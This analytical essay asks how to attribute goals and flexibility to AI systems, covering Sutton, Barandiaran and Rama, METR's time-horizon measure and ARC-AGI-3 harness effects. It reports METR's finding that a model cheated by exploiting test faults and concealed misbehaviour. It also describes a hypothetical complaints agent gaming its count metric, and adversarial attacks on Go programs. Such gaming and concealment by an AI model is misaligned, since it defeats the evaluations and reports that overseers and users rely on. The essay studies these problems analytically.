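The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton asked how we can tell whether something has a goal. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton's answer relies on Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires to predict what it will do.

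According to Sutton, a system seeks a goal if understanding it through its outcomes is more useful than understanding it through its mechanisms. Someone who lives with a thermostat will find it more useful to think of it as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it will find it more useful to think about the wiring. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on the relationship between the system and an observer.

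An opponent who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. The prediction is equally good whether the program learned from rewards, copied another program or got its knowledge from programmers, so all three kinds of program have the same goal.

The complaints agent could be trying to help customers or to lower the count as easily as possible. These goals lead to different predictions only where a shortcut is available, so only those cases help us choose between them. Suppose the agent deals with 100 inboxes. In 80, writing proper replies is the only way to lower the count, and the agent writes them. In the other 20 it could take a shortcut, and it does so in 15. If we assume it is trying to help customers, we predict its behaviour correctly in 85 cases, compared with 95 if we assume it is trying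 to lower the count as easily as possible. If it had taken only 5 shortcuts, the figures would be reversed.

Sutton and three colleagues have also proposed that maximising total reward may be enough to explain intelligence, which he discusses in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). But reward may not provide a goal that is independent of an observer, because a finished program may no longer receive any rewards, and we would still have to decide what it is trying to do.

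One danger is that an observer could always find some goal that the system achieves. Barandiaran and Rama raise this problem for theories that identify a goal with whatever state a system tends towards. On such a theory, no agent could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Sutton's criterion can avoid this if we attribute a goal based on many cases and then use it to judge the next one. A chess program that usually wins still has winning as its goal when it loses. The criterion's dependence on the observer is harder to remove. Two people with different interests may reasonably attribute different goals to the same machine, which makes success rates difficult to compare.

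### Goals that come from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama think that an agent has purposes of its own only if it has to keep itself going. A living body produces its own parts, which depend on one another, and Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behaviour. A habit strengthens itself through use, and an animal's habits support one another and form a way of life that the animal has to maintain. Its particular goals serve the general goal of maintaining that way of life. In their example, a party guest looks for ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding it in a café. The drink satisfies the guest's thirst, but it is also part of feeling at ease in company.

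Failure is especially important in their account. An agent with a real goal adjusts to obstacles, much as Mayr and Vetter's adaptive agents do. If it still fails, it tries again differently or gives up and turns to another goal. Babies of about 8 to 12 months meet these requirements even when they make a well-known mistake. After finding a toy several times in one place, they search there again even though they have just watched an adult hide it somewhere else. When they don't find it, they look at other people more, which suggests they notice something has gone wrong.

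Machines can show much of the same pattern. A chess program can adjust its estimates after losing, and the complaints agent found a new method when the first stopped working. But Barandiaran and Rama think these machines have nothing of their own at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly conclude that language models are not the product of their own activity and don't generate their own goals. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

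A person who dies for a cause seems to be a counterexample, because she pursues a goal that ends her life. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that she is maintaining an identity that includes her habits and commitments as well as her body. But the more broadly we define self-maintenance, the less obvious it is that machines must lack it. For example, a program that had to earn the money for its own computing power could lose the means to keep running.

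Their account helps to explain why failure matters to an animal, but we can count successes without it. They accept that an artefact can be directed towards an end that somebody else has set, and we can measure how often it achieves that end.

### Survival and intelligence

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* (2020), the philosopher Oisin Deery also bases his argument on the needs of living things. He argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are also the proper measure of it. Evolution has not shaped artificial systems, so their developers would have to provide something equivalent. They could represent it explicitly in the system or replicate what evolution does, but Deery thinks it is unclear how to do either. He concludes that we cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

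Butlin's comparison of learning with natural selection provides the best reply, although he was not answering Deery.

| | Natural selection | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | A single system |
| What spreads, persists or disappears | Traits | Network settings or ways of behaving |
| What it has to deal with | The environment each generation faces | The inputs the system receives |
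| What determines the outcome | How many offspring organisms leave | Feedback on the system's outputs |

In both processes, features persist because of their effects and can build up into complex abilities. Butlin admits that the comparison isn't perfect. People choose a machine's rewards, whereas nobody chose what a raven needs to survive, and this difference favours Deery. But people also chose which sheepdogs to breed, and this doesn't make sheepdogs less intelligent.

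Survival also seems too narrow a measure. We don't judge a mathematician's intelligence by how much her theorems help her stay alive. Deery's argument is more persuasive about the variety of needs an animal has to meet. A raven has to feed, avoid predators and look after its young, often at the same time, while a chess program only has to win at chess. This is a good reason to expect chess programs to have narrower intelligence than ravens, but not to deny that they have any.

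### A score that depends on the goal

The choice of goal already affects how researchers measure AI systems. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. If a model completes 90 per cent of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 10 per cent of day-long tasks, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes every task within minutes.

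When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model sometimes obtained information about the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

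METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also worked out the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the rule for counting cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves three honestly, fails at three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is shorter than ten hours. If we leave out the tasks it cheated on, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent, and the horizon is exactly ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer than ten hours.

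METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, leaving those attempts out also makes it look more capable than it is.

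METR judged from the model's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied those results and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's standard rule measures the model against the purpose of the people who set the tasks. Counting cheating as success treats a high score as the goal, however the model gets it. To choose between these two goals on Butlin's account, we would need to know what the model's training had rewarded. On Sutton's account, we would ask which goal best predicts what the model does. The answer might vary with the instructions, since METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Barandiaran and Rama would say that the model has no purpose of its own under any of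 the rules.

The standard rule is the most useful for deciding what work to give the model, since someone who orders a program usually wants it to do more than pass the tests. But the rule can also hide the model's ability, because finding a fault in a test may take considerable skill, and a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly.

### When the goal is not the intended one

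Fridland's conditions refer to the agent's own goals, whether or not anyone else approves of them. A burglar who finds the door locked and tries a window is adapting intelligently. The complaints agent also meets both conditions as Halina words them if its goal is to lower the count, because it found another method when the first one stopped working. It fails if its goal is to help customers.

As with the children who copied the useless step, we can't attribute a goal to an agent just because the agent achieved it. The most practical approach is to look for the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour across many situations, and use what we know about its training as further evidence. Concealment can also be informative, since an agent that had merely misunderstood its task would have no reason to hide what it did. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, but doesn't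 say how often concealment accompanied cheating on the tasks.

We could also correct the agent's information and see what changes. The shop owner could tell her agent that an empty message doesn't count as an answer. If it then writes proper replies, it had probably misunderstood her. If it sends every customer the same irrelevant paragraph, it is more likely to be flexibly pursuing a lower count.

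## Whether artificial agents change strategy in new situations

When the shop owner corrects her agent, she finds out whether it can drop a method that no longer serves its goal. Researchers have run similar tests on game-playing programs, whose goals are clear and whose opponents are easy to change. AlphaGo can't transfer its skill beyond standard Go, although Halina allows that it may be creative within the game.

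AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, partly overcame this limit in 2017 with AlphaZero. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules and let it play against itself. The same learning method produced players that beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network's skills did not carry over to other games, so the one that had mastered chess could not play Go.

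### Losing the same way again

AlphaGo at least seems flexible within standard Go. Experiments with a similar program, KataGo, suggest that this flexibility has gaps.

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing Go well. Its most effective trick is to let KataGo surround some of its stones and then surround the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to win with it without computer help.

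These defeats happened under the ordinary rules of Go. The same trick will beat KataGo again in the next game, because a loss doesn't change the program unless its developers retrain it. A human champion might lose this way once or twice but would soon learn to watch the ring.

The adversary had practised against unchanging copies of KataGo for a very large number of games. A human player would probably turn out to have weaknesses too if their style never changed and an opponent could play them again at will.

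In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to defend Go programs against the trick with hand-made training examples, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same encirclement. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular traps but not the danger they had in common.

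### Rules that change without warning

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to test directly whether people change strategy. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and learns only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. If each possible match fits only one rule, a perfect sorter makes one error when the rule changes and at most one more before finding the new rule. An inflexible person keeps sorting by the old rule long after it has stopped working.

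In 2025 Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the test to three language models that can process images: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models received the cards as text and reasoned step by step, they switched rules at least as well as people do. Their performance depended heavily on both the text format and the step-by-step reasoning. The test is famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it, which may have prepared them for the rule change.

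Researchers can also alter a familiar problem so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. For instance, completing the square shows that the smallest value of x² + 6x is −9. If we add that x can't be negative, the smallest value is 0, but anyone who completes the square out of habit will still answer −9. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 difficult competition problems in this way. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of this drop may have occurred because the altered problems were harder. But the researchers also found models applying learned methods without checking whether they still worked.

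All these models are now far behind the best, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. The more lasting problem is that a model's training data may have included something very similar to the test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, reduces this difficulty by using new games, most of which it doesn't publish. It continues the series that began with Chollet's visual puzzles. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Nobody tells the agent what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

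A store of ready-made answers like the one in Block's machine would not work here. There are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible grids, or about 10⁴⁹³², and although most would never appear in a game, it is hard to predict which games the designers will choose.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rewards agents that learn from few actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent's score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the agent's number, then squared and capped at 100 per cent. If the human figure is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent, and one that takes 50 scores 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice the human number of actions on each would score only 25 per cent overall. Thinking does not lower the score, since only actions in the game count.

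People solved all 135 environments without instructions, but this doesn't mean each person would score 100 per cent. The Decoder reported at the launch that the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead described the baseline as the median number of actions among people who completed a level.

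### From half a per cent to the ceiling

At the launch, the best score among leading models was 0.37 per cent, which rose to 0.50 per cent when ARC Prize revised the results in April. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also uses the memory features that each developer designed for its model.

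| Model | Date reported, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, as rescored | April | 0.50% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 70.3% | 100% |
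| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December | 81.2% | Not given |

The December figures come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, so they are less certain than those ARC Prize published itself. Faisal also reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries had to run offline, scored 72.56 per cent. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which don't involve interaction, the winning competition score rose from the 24 per cent reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) to 91.25 per cent a year later.

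Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected a gap between machines and people in the number of actions to remain even once machines could finish the games, but it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has figured out how a game works.

The records of play are better evidence of flexibility than the scores, because they show what changed. Astra developed a shorthand for noting the positions of objects, the lengths of mechanisms and the order of planned moves. In another setup, called PRO-LONG, it could also write and run code. In a maze-like game, it began with a program for finding its way. It then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. These are changes in representation as well as behaviour,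 and they helped it win.

### What the harness contributes

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from the same model on the same games, so the difference must come mainly from the surrounding software. OpenAI had already investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. If each grid cell takes one character, a picture of the game takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 pictures.

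OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarising older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra.

Astra's score depended far less on how much it reasoned than on what it could remember. With the Standard harness, it scored from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Saved reasoning alone seems unlikely to explain this last result, since there should have been little reasoning to save at that setting. The better handling of long conversations may also have helped.

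These differences make it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. With the Standard harness for both, the score still rises enormously, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

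### Whose flexibility it is

If a change of software can add 37 points, perhaps we shouldn't attribute the flexibility to the model at all. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. Because an agent's performance generally changes when its context does, they argue that this disposition always belongs to the agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents.

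They compare this with a battery, a wire and a socket. The battery can produce a current, the wire can carry it and the socket can pass it on, but only the three together have the disposition to light a bulb. Similarly, a language model can't play a game without a harness, the software around it, and a harness can't play one without a model.

This seems right about who or what completes the task, but we can still ask what each part contributes. If the bulb is dim, an electrician can replace the battery and then the wire to find out which is at fault. We can test agents the same way. In the chicken's tic-tac-toe game, replacing the bird with another trained animal would leave the moves just as good, while replacing the circuitry with a device that chose at random would make them much worse.

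With ARC-AGI-3, replacing either part makes a difference. A better model in the same harness raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, and a better harness for the same model raised it from 62.7 to 99.9. Memory alone was not enough, since Sol reached only 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning. (That figure is for the public games, so the comparison with Astra is rough.)

The kind of help the harness gives also matters. The Decoder reports a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in a hand-built harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was built for and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained its builders' knowledge of the first game. Anyone who saw only the first score would credit the model with flexibility it had not shown.

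Zeng and colleagues' own harness, Schema, is harder to judge. It has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, they report scores of 99 per cent with two Anthropic models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models. The harness supplies a method for discovering a game's rules, including when to check and revise ideas about them, though not the rules themselves. Some of the flexibility therefore comes from the people who designed that method.

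ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and they may be somewhat too high. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using another model or setting, and kept the higher result. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, also claims 99.95 per cent for Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16. Results on public games can also be a poor guide to results on hidden ones, as one entrant found in a competition for ARC-AGI-3 agents (ARC Prize 2026). That entrant scored best with all the entry's extra machinery switched off.

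The Provider Adapter gives more modest help. It preserves what the model has worked out but doesn't guide how it investigates a game. In Astra's case, the model seems to produce the useful changes, and the memory keeps them available long enough to help.

### The same harness for everyone

Barack and Jaegle also conclude that we can't compare different agents' intelligence on one scale, because each agent is suited to its own context. This objection still applies to the Standard harness, which gives every model the same context, because the same software can suit one model better than another. For example, OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in conditions they weren't trained for.

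ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and believes a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it. It now reports scores with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter because they are useful for different questions. In Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the Provider Adapter, where both models score close to the maximum.

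The comparison is still meaningful, because we can say which model does better with each kind of memory, even if the order changes. A better objection is that neither score has to be the model's real ability, since coping with poor memory and making good use of better memory are both useful.

### Do language models transfer knowledge poorly?

*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) argues that language models are good at abstract prediction but have trouble transferring knowledge in a way that suits the context. The paper starts from *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce its errors by revising the prediction or acting on the world. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can change her expectation or turn on the heating.

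Poth and colleagues see intelligent behaviour as a kind of control that depends on accurate predictions, which an organism must be able to carry into new contexts. One way to do this is *re-concretisation*, in which the organism uses direct experience to fit something abstract it has learned to a new situation. A cyclist on a borrowed bicycle, for example, knows what brakes do, but she has to squeeze these ones to learn how hard they grip. Having a body gives an organism this kind of experience. Poth and colleagues think that AI models, by contrast, often generalise at the expense of detail.

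This now looks too strong as a claim about language models in general. Astra fitted general ideas, such as rotation and length, to games it had not seen, down to the exact coordinates of each control. It did so by acting and observing the results, which resembles re-concretisation without a body. The effect of memory does support part of the argument, since Astra did much better when it could make full use of its experience of a game.

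However, success in these games may not carry over to the physical world. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Brakes do not always respond so predictably. GPT-6 Astra can master abstract games, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored only 29.8 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot from camera images.

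Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on the same test, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Fable 5.2 also outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots, and that its skill extends to robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on. These are the company's own claims, and the model may have trained on similar tasks. But such a large improvement between two versions makes it hard to believe that a language model needs its own body to acquire this kind of control.

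Another result supports Poth and colleagues more strongly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Its improvement over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

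Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from skill at a kind of game rather than at coping with the unknown. People benefit from practice with a genre too, and someone who has played many video games will quickly guess what a key is for. Still, a high score is weaker evidence of transfer if the new games are very similar to the old ones. This also applies to later models, since their developers could have studied the format.

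Poth and colleagues think an adaptive system should also change its own goals as conditions change. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this. An agent has to discover what counts as winning, but it has no reason to adopt a different goal.

### Change that lasts

A language model's network normally stays the same while it plays a game. The model keeps what it learns about the game in its notes and the conversation, and when these disappear it has to start again. Such learning is a change within a task, whereas a lasting change would still help the agent after the task was over, as Bird 4's solution to the string problem did.

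An agent that remembers a game's controls can need far fewer actions than one that forgets them, even if a score doesn't show the difference. Suppose two agents each need 60 actions to work out the controls and 40 more to win, so both finish the first game in 100. If they then play nine more games with the same controls, the agent that remembers them needs 40 actions per game and 460 for all ten games, while the one that forgets needs 100 per game and 1,000 in total.

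The flexibility condition requires only change within a task. Neither Halina's wording nor Fridland's definition of learning specifies how long a change must last, which seems right. A person with severe amnesia who works out how to open an unfamiliar lock has acted intelligently, even if she has to work it out again tomorrow.

Pei Wang's account gives a more mixed result. A model that revises its ideas during a game is adaptive while the game lasts. If the harness wipes its memory afterwards, the model will approach the same game the same way the next day, as an instinctive system would. KataGo does worse on this account because it responds to each move but doesn't revise how it evaluates danger, either during the game or afterwards.

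Astra gained lasting general knowledge about mazes and patrols from training, before it played. In that respect it has gone beyond AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game, whereas a single Astra plays them all. But OpenAI decided when to start and stop this training. Once people are using the model, its experience changes the network only if the company trains it again.

Saved notes could make some changes last without retraining. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of an agent a series of games that have different rules but share an underlying idea, and letting only one copy keep its notes between games. If the copy with notes needed fewer and fewer actions, it would be transferring what it had learned. If its notes led it to repeat an old solution that no longer worked, it would be showing the same rigidity as a person who keeps sorting cards by colour after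 the rule has changed.
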